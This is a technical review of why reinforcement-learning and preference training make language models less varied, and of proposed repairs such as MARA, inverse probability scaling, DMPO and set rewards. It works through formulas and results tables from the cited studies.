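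The usual KL penalty, KL(π, π_ref), is called reverse KL, and swapping the two distributions gives forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible policy can match both peaks of a two-peaked distribution under either measure. A single Gaussian is too simple to do this, so it fits one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. Behavioral cloning with a Gaussian policy minimizes forward KL, which is why its most likely action was to hit the obstacle. A popular explanation for why reward maximization settles on one answer relies on this contrast between the two measures, which need not hold for a flexible policy.

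They also derive the best policy when the penalty is forward KL:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. When rewards are equal, the odds again match the reference model's. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal reference probabilities, the formula gives odds of 4.2 to 1 at β = 0.05 and about 200 to 1 at β = 0.001. At small β, forward KL therefore favors the higher-reward answer far less strongly than reverse KL does, but a user would still rarely see the second answer.

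The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), therefore concludes that both penalties tend to favor a single high-reward region at common settings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the choice of penalty. They call reverse KL mode-seeking and argue that researchers have neglected the alternatives. The odds of 200 to 1 and 10⁴³ to 1 suggest that the choice matters but doesn't remove the problem.

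### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and a reward model to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and prove that this prevents mode collapse. The exponential in the formula for π* is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too.

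The two results are compatible because they use different definitions. Juneja and colleagues define collapse as an answer's probability reaching zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the second answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That is above zero, so it satisfies the theorem, but nobody would ever see that answer. GX-Chen and colleagues' stricter definition is the useful one for developers who want variety.

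The entropy bonus helps in a way that the KL penalty alone cannot. If the bonus has weight η, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β + η)) · exp(R(y)/(β + η)). With β and η both at 0.05, the odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the odds of 7.4 to 1 become 2.7 to 1. But the bonus also makes bad answers more likely.

### How common answers pull ahead during training

The formula for π* describes the policy at the end of perfect training with a penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the probabilities change when the policy maximizes expected reward alone. According to their abstract, the log-odds between two answers grow in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If the rate equals that difference, rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 give odds of exp(0.1t) after training for time t. At t = 20 the odds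 are 7.4 to 1, the same as with a penalty of β = 0.05, but without the penalty they keep growing.

Their theorem gives a different rate, which applies to ordinary gradient ascent when the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the current probability of answer i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two good answers with equal rewards have the same a, which is positive as long as some answers are bad. The more common of the two therefore gets the larger boost.

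Suppose the policy starts with 45% A, 5% B and 50% bad answers, and that A and B have a reward of 1 and the bad answers 0. The odds of A to B are then 9 to 1. Solving the equation (a calculation that is not in the paper) shows that they rise to about 80 to 1 when bad answers are down to 1%, and to about 800 to 1 at 0.01%. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but with equal rewards it slows down as the bad answers disappear. A KL penalty would counteract this growth, since the best policy under the penalty has odds of 9 to 1.

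An answer can also be common because there are many ways to reach it. In one experiment, a policy moved across a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other. Trained with GRPO, the policy reached both early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. An answer that can be worded in many ways may have the same advantage.

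Chance also matters because real training estimates each update from a small sample, so one of two equally good answers may get more reinforcement by luck and then keep its lead. This could explain why a run would settle on 2 when the original model preferred 1.

### When the policy cannot represent the variety

If correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, then as β approaches zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all incorrect answers removed. The filtered model keeps all the variety of the reference model's correct answers, but a policy may be unable to represent it.

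Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each digit by looking only at the one before it, so it no longer has access to the first digit when it chooses the last. These are the trained policies for several values of β:

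| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. As β fell, the share of correct sequences rose to nearly 100%, but the policy achieved this by repeating one of them.

Dymetman also fitted a policy of the same limited kind directly to the filtered model using forward KL. It stayed varied but was correct only 39% of the time. Neither policy is clearly better here, because the first policy is nearly always right but repetitive. The varied policy fails much like the Gaussian that covers both sides of the obstacle and often hits it.

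Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, though Dymetman cites results showing that they cannot exactly reproduce the filtered model for some simple tests of correctness. Dymetman calls collapse at small β in such models a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Flexibility alone does not prevent collapse, since a policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when training started directly with a very small β. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

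For rewards of 0 and 1, developers can also calculate the β they need. If the reference model is correct with probability a, the best policy is correct with probability μ when

1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − a) / a)

For the trained model to be correct 90% of the time, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference model is correct half the time, a β of 0.22 is enough for 99% accuracy. A β of 0.001 is far smaller than any of these targets requires.

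### Raising the reward of rare good answers

The repairs that follow keep the usual training loop and change the distribution that it aims for. (Others score a whole set of answers together or train the policy with a label for each mode.) GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, which adjusts rewards so that all good answers become equally likely:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them.
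2. Answers above a threshold count as good. If the range of scores is unknown, the threshold can be an upper percentile of the batch.
3. The good answer that is most probable under the reference model becomes the anchor, z.
4. Each good answer y gets the reward R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Other answers keep their original rewards.

When we put the new reward into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same probability. In the 9-to-1 example with β = 0.05, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.11, which makes the two answers equally likely. MARA also removes differences among the original rewards above the threshold, so answers that scored 1.0 and 0.9 become equally likely.

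However, it equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not modes. If one good idea has ten acceptable wordings and another has only one, the first idea gets ten times the probability.

On the task of writing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. They used a second reward model to check the results on new prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of answer each policy gave:

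| Training | Training reward model | Second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.6 |

The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a noticeable gain. Ordinary training barely reduced the count, so there was little diversity to recover. Embedding-based diversity did not improve with MARA and stayed below the untrained model's.

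In a third experiment, MARA modified REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. The modified version found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules across two tasks and two quality thresholds. The number of structurally different groups of molecules stayed about the same or fell slightly, so most of the additional molecules were probably variations on familiar structures.

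### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. A common answer still gets more updates, but each is proportionally weaker. Training settles when every answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 give odds of 1.1 to 1, and equal rewards give even odds.

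The method estimates each answer's probability from a group of sampled answers. Suppose six of eight answers are A, one is B and one is bad, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Dividing each reward by the answer's estimated probability gives 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each A, 1/0.125 = 8 for B and 0 for the bad answer. GRPO's normalization within the group turns these into −0.29 for each A, +2.60 for B and −0.87 for the bad answer. Training then makes A less likely, even though it is correct, because it is too common. Ordinary GRPO would have given both A and B +0.38. The method sets a minimum for the estimated probability to avoid extreme values.

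The researchers tested it on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid solutions, all of them known. One type asks for every arrangement of blocks that fits a view from above. They measured the share of the valid solutions that the trained model found:

| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Genetic logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

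This is strong evidence because the test directly counts different correct solutions. But the method's performance depends on group size. With only four samples per group, it found 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO.

The results on molecules are less certain. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 molecules above a threshold of 0.80 with inverse probability scaling and just 1 with REINVENT. GX-Chen and colleagues reported 5,433 for REINVENT on the same task and threshold, and it needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find the first hundred. Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000 evaluations, so the budget does not explain the difference, and their REINVENT baseline was probably unusually weak.

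Counting identical answers works for final results and molecules but not for open-ended text or images, which almost never repeat exactly. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide the reward by a measure of how crowded an answer's region of embedding space is:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2h²)

The sum runs over the embeddings yⱼ of all answers in the group, and h sets how close two answers must be to count as similar. An isolated answer has a ρ of about 1, and each of ten nearly identical answers has a ρ of about 10.

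In a navigation task with four equally good regions, GRPO sent the agent to the same region every time, while density-aware scaling sent it to each region between 23.6% and 25.8% of the time. In a second test, a language model rewrote prompts for an image generator and received a reward of 1 whenever the image's similarity to the original prompt was above 0.20. For a Qwen3 model on one set of prompts, density-aware scaling raised the effective number of different images from 9.5 to 20.1, but average similarity to the prompt fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Some of the variety therefore came from images that fit the prompt less well but still earned a reward of 1. With a reward that also increased with similarity and visual appeal, the gain was smaller, from 8.8 to 13.0, and similarity stayed at 0.24.

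The effective number of images depended on the width h. It was 10.0 at h = 10, 19.8 at h = 25 and 12.1 at h = 30. If h is very small, every answer looks isolated, and if it is very large, all answers look alike. Either way, the method divides all the rewards by about the same number, so it has no effect.

### Matching a distribution over sampled answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the GRPO training loss. Its method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), assigns two shares to each answer in a sampled group. The target share pᵢ is proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where rᵢ is the answer's reward. The policy's share qᵢ is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. The added term is λ times the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

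The best settings were α between 0.8 and 1.2 and λ between 0.3 and 0.7. With α = 1, if four answers have a reward of 1 and four have 0, each good answer has a target share of 0.18 and each bad one 0.07. Together the bad answers get 27% of the target, so the GRPO part of the loss has to remove them.

Li and colleagues state that with a very large λ, the policy would sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α). This does not hold, because the method averages log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose two 400-token answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With α = 1, a perfect match requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.1 per token, or 40 over the whole answer. The policy would then write the better answer about 10¹⁷ times as often as the other, whereas exp(r/α) implies odds of only 1.1 to 1. The method does give equal probability to equally good answers of the same length.

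The main tests were ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through several cities. The quality score compares each solution with a conventional solver's, and invalid solutions score 0. On problems described in text, DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On problems with pictures, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the problems with pictures, about the same as GRPO, so the improvement depends on combining it with GRPO.

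None of these scores measures the number of different solutions. Li and colleagues infer from DMPO's better solutions that it explores more, which is plausible. But they also report that its policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, so the evidence that DMPO preserves variety is much weaker than the HypoSpace evidence for inverse probability scaling.

### What happens when the reward model is wrong

All of these repairs rely on the reward model to identify the good answers. Suppose the reference model gives one good answer 90% of the time, another 9.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Both good answers have a reward of 1. The reward model may mistakenly give the bad answer 1 as well, or it may give it 2, as a reward that peaks between good solutions would. The table shows the bad answer's resulting share, with β = 0.05 for the KL penalty and α = 1 for DMPO:

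| Method | Bad answer scores 1 | Bad answer scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| MARA with a threshold of 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 33% | 50% |
| DMPO's target for a group with one of each answer | 33% | 58% |

If the reward model merely accepts the bad answer, the ordinary penalty is the safest method, because the reference model rarely gives that answer. MARA removes this protection for answers that score above the threshold, and inverse probability scaling promotes the bad answer because it is rare. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward model fails to penalize them. DMPO is less vulnerable to this problem than the table suggests, because an answer that the policy almost never writes will seldom appear in a group.

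If the reward model wrongly gives a bad answer the highest score, ordinary training produces a policy that gives almost only that answer, while the repairs still leave a substantial share for the good answers. This benefit is limited, since a robot that hits the obstacle a third of the time is still useless. The benefit can also disappear. If MARA's threshold is a percentile that only the bad answer exceeds, the policy will give almost nothing else. The GRPO part of DMPO also pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answer.

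Inverse probability scaling has a further problem with learned rewards, because its result depends on where zero is. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the bad answer gets no probability. Adding 10 to each reward leaves a Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged but raises the bad answer's share to 10/32, or 31%. Small positive rewards also add up. If two good answers have a reward of 1 and 1,000 bad ones have a reward of 0.01 each, the bad answers together get 83% of the probability. Adding a constant doesn't affect the KL penalty or DMPO, because it cancels in the exponentials.

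Density-aware scaling can favor a mediocre answer that lies between two good clusters. Suppose eight robots in a group pass the obstacle on the left, seven pass on the right and one crashes in the middle, with rewards of 1 for each pass and 0.2 for the crash. If h is small compared with the distance between the three paths, the scaled rewards are about 0.13 on the left, 0.14 on the right and 0.2 for the crash, so the next update makes the crash more likely.

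MARA, inverse probability scaling and DMPO can't restore a good answer that the reward model scores too low. If a rare good answer gets a reward of 0, MARA leaves that reward unchanged because it is below the threshold. Inverse probability scaling divides the 0 by a small number, which is still 0. DMPO gives the answer the same target share as any other failure in the group.

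## How language models lose variety, and how training can preserve it

Language models usually give less varied answers after the training that turns them into chatbots. A reward model that favors one kind of answer could cause this, but it cannot be the only cause. In two open model families, training models to imitate example answers removed more variety than training them on preferences did. Variety also shrinks when training uses a program to check answers instead of a preference model.

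### Measuring variety

The most direct measure of variety is the number of distinct answers in K samples for one prompt. Someone has to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for names of US states and hard for stories. If only correct answers are counted, the number also tends to rise with accuracy. Suppose a question has two correct answers. One model is right 20% of the time and gives each correct answer equally often. Another is always right but gives the same answer 95% of the time. In eight samples, the first model gives 1.14 distinct correct answers on average and the second gives 1.34, although the second is far more repetitive.

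To avoid this, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, calculate how likely two correct answers are to differ:

pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. The first model gets 0.50 and the second gets 0.095. This measure doesn't depend on how often a model is right, and rare solutions barely affect it. If a question had more correct solutions and the second model spread its remaining 5% over 50 of them, its score would rise only to 0.097.

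For open-ended text, researchers often measure embedding spread, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt. With embeddings of length 1, this is the V of the averaging identity, apart from a small correction for not comparing an answer with itself. A low V helps make a single prototype safe, but among a model's own answers it means that the model repeats itself. Sets of answers with the same spread can have different numbers of clusters. Two tight, equally large clusters at right angles have a spread of about 0.5, and a loose cloud with no clusters can have the same spread. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, 1 for 16 identical answers and 16 for 16 answers with perpendicular embeddings.

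In mathematics and programming, researchers can count solution strategies. The count depends on the rule for telling strategies apart. For example, if the rule compares the syntax trees of programs, two versions of the same algorithm can count as different strategies.

Counting different words can be a misleading way to measure variety, because a model's stories can become more similar even as their wording becomes more varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that, on story prompts, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while the embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

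### How repetitive chatbots are

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8. Answers to different prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to different prompts are an easy comparison, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a style. When a language model sorted answers to the same prompt by their main idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When the sorting was based on embeddings, 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all pairs did so in one of their tests. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers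 express the same idea, although the models do seem to repeat ideas.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, and many other comparisons appeared in small numbers. The answers are less varied than two equal clusters would be, but they also include comparisons that fit neither cluster. Neither team measured how varied human answers are, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

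Prompts with a known target distribution give clearer evidence of lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniform choice among options, instruction-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

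### Which training stage removes the variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues, who cite this result, measured the loss of variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, with 16 answers per prompt.

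The Think and Instruct versions went through up to three stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts it to favor the better answer in each of many pairs. DPO has the same KL-penalized objective as ordinary preference training, but it fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass an automatic check. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change in embedding spread, in percentage points of the base model's spread:

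| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

If we count only the losses, the preference stage (DPO) accounts for 4 of the 66 points lost in Think (6%) and 23 of the 66 lost in Instruct (35%). These figures are a rough guide to the effect of preferences, because imitation comes first and leaves less variety for DPO to remove. They also combine the effects of the preference data and the optimization.

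The imitation data seem to greatly affect how much spread a model keeps. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's imitation stage and then imitated answers from more sources, which restored about 40% of the lost spread. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's spread but solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

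Imitation also removed the most variety in Tulu 3, another open family. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked its 70-billion-parameter versions to continue poems. The embedding spread was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after DPO, so imitation caused 71% of the loss up to that point.

Models don't all lose variety at the same stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test fell into a single cluster of meaning. Training examples can also explain repetition without a reward model. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training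 data.

### When the model can no longer give the other answer

A chatbot that recommends the same recipe by default may still offer a vegan one when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages this ability.

The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used imitation on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama-3.1. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of training.

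With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default. They also became worse at answering from the other side when a prompt explicitly asked them to. With imitation, the default shifted on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data.

The loss occurred mostly because the models had become worse at recognizing which of two answers expressed a described value. Training them only on such recognition questions restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default behavior mostly unchanged.

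This experiment shows that imitation and DPO can cause the same damage as training with a reward model. It doesn't measure how much variety commercial chatbots lose, because the researchers deliberately supplied one-sided data. Real preference data are rarely so one-sided, but even a small majority can have a large effect. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward advantage of 0.20. With a KL weight of 0.05 and equal probabilities under the reference model, the best policy produces A 98% of the time.

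Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which sets the share of each view separately from the reward. Developers choose how often each view should appear, and a language model judges which view an answer expresses. If the target is met exactly, the best policy gives each view its chosen share, and answers that express the same view keep the relative probabilities they have in the ordinary KL-penalized optimum. In the 55% example, a 50–50 target would bring answer B back to half the responses. In their experiments, the method improved the reward for one value while moving the views expressed about another value closer to the target.

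### How much of the lost variety was wrong answers

Some loss of variety is desirable, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this from the loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding spread twice on tasks with automatic checks, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. The table shows how much of the drop remained among correct answers:

| Task | Share of the drop that remained |
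|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The objection that training only removes errors is nearly right for HumanEval but mostly wrong for IFEval. Even the HumanEval result depends on how variety is measured, because the Think model's correct programs were still structurally uniform when the researchers compared their syntax trees.

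Stories have no correct answer to check. On story prompts, training reduced the effective number of different answers from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The individual stories are probably much better, but a reader who asks for several will get less variety.

Variety can also help when there is only one right answer. If a model's errors differ, the most common of 16 answers is often correct even when a single answer is unreliable. On GSM8K, choosing the most common answer raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model was already at 93% and gained only 0.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, this method made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

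### Whether reward models treat equally good answers equally

The most direct evidence is the human ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected. As the introduction described, reward-model scores agreed less well with people when answers were similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. These pairs are more relevant to training, which depends on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

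The models' score differences correlated less with human preferences when more annotators considered the two answers similar, and on pairs that divided the annotators. As with the ratings, part of this drop is probably statistical.

The same weakness appeared in four language models acting as judges and in the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers, so it is not specific to reward models. The results suggest that scores are unreliable when differences in quality are small or disputed, but they do not show that scores rise toward one central answer. Jiang and colleagues did not test for that, which would require scoring two different good answers and a worse blend of them.

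### Annotators' preference for familiar text

A reward model can also learn a bias from the people who label its data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar and is easy to read. Ignoring random noise, they write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the real quality of answer y, and π_ref(y) is its probability under a base model, which measures how typical the text is. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

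They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, raters tended to give the more typical answer the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing, for example, may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the effect could be a reasonable preference rather than a bias.

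For two answers with the same real quality, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β then has odds of

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))^(1 + α/β)

Without the bias, reference odds of 9 to 1 stay at 9 to 1. With α equal to β, they become 81 to 1.

The measured values of α cannot be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. If the reward model learned this preference exactly, the odds would rise from 9 to 1 to about 12 to 1 at β = 0.05, and to about 2.5 million to 1 at β = 0.001. Whether a preference of this size does serious damage depends heavily on the KL penalty.

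Unlike a single-prototype reward, a typicality reward favors whatever was already common, wherever it lies in embedding space. If the base model writes two answers equally often and a blend of them rarely, log π_ref has two equal peaks and is lower for the blend. This bias comes from the annotators, so a more accurate reward model would not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the same point about a perfectly estimated reward.

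### Recovering variety by asking for it

Verbalized Sampling, the method that gives the paper its title, asks the model for several answers and their probabilities in a single prompt, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. These are the embedding spreads, averaged over several models:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
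|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| A list of answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, which alone provided 89% of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers.

These results show that much of the variety is still in the model. With Tulu 3 after DPO, Verbalized Sampling raised the spread on poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. The results do not show that typicality bias caused the collapse, since asking for a list would help no matter what had made the first answer so dominant. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the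 model's written reasoning. Doing so did not restore variety, which is only weak evidence about whether prompts that ask for several answers can.

Greater spread does not always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models. Telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés spread the embeddings over more dimensions, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

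### Losing strategies when a program gives the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so neither annotators' tastes nor a learned reward model can favor one correct solution over another.

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which the checking program also identifies the solution that the model used. The tasks include coloring a graph so that no connected points match, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and writing Python programs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on five kinds of task and repeated each run five times. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way. After training with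 one of the methods, the number fell to as low as 22.

The feedback described in the previous section explains this loss of variety, because it favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers. The effect also appears in Olmo 3, where the final RLVR stage reduced the spread of the Instruct version's answers on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's spread.

The benchmark also shows that extra sampling can add little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it found an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. OpenAI's training involves more than RLVR, so we cannot attribute this repetition to any one stage.

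To preserve variety during training, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the first time it appears. They later train the model equally on all the stored examples, in addition to its normal training. If nine of ten correct samples use solution A and one uses B, normal training reinforces A nine times as often, but the added training reinforces both equally. The method increased both accuracy and pairwise diversity at three model sizes. It requires an extra training update and a program that can tell solutions apart, and it cannot recover a solution that the model never produced.

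In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that losing variety in strategies eventually destroys a model's accuracy as well. In their experiments, several RLVR methods improved for a while and then suddenly failed, even with a KL penalty. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model short descriptions of different approaches to each problem and stops any one approach from dominating the updates. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points.

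The timing fits their explanation, but a model can use a narrow strategy and still be accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always repeated its coloring and was always right. So something else may have contributed to the sudden failures, such as unstable updates that damaged both variety and accuracy.

### Rewarding a set of answers

A reward for one answer gives the policy no reason to produce a second. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead have the model write K different answers in one response and reward it for the number that are valid:

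R = number of answers in the set that belong to the list of valid answers

If A and B are both valid, the set {A, B} gets a reward of 2, while A with a wrong answer gets 1. A separate penalty discourages duplicates, so repeating the favorite answer no longer increases the reward. With K = 1, this is the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B with three tasks. In the medical task, the model reads a patient's symptoms and lists three possible diagnoses. Several can be valid, because the symptoms do not settle the matter:

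| Training and use | Correct diagnoses per set | Chosen diagnosis is correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-answer reward, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| One-answer reward, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Set reward, asked for three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

The model trained with the set reward found more valid diagnoses with little more than half the tokens, because it reasons once instead of three times. Its first diagnosis was correct less often, at 42%. But the one-answer model also dropped to 42% when the researchers asked it for three diagnoses, so the loss seems to come from listing several answers rather than from the new reward.

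On programming problems, the set reward increased the number of correct programs per set from 0.98 to 1.35 and the accuracy of the first program from 29% to 49%. The second gain may be due more to the choice of comparison than to the method, since the untrained model reached 34% when asked for several programs. On questions with missing background information, the number of correct answers per set rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but the accuracy of the first answer stayed at 19%.

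In a second version, the model also gives a confidence q in each answer, and the reward is reduced by the average of (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. If a diagnosis is valid 40% of the time, the expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.4, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward. A user can then see which of the three diagnoses the model rates most likely.

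The set reward has some limits. If a question has six valid answers and K is 3, the model can earn full marks by always listing the same three. If K is larger than the number of valid answers, the model has to fill the remaining places with wrong answers. The rule for duplicates also matters, since "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are different strings that express much the same idea.

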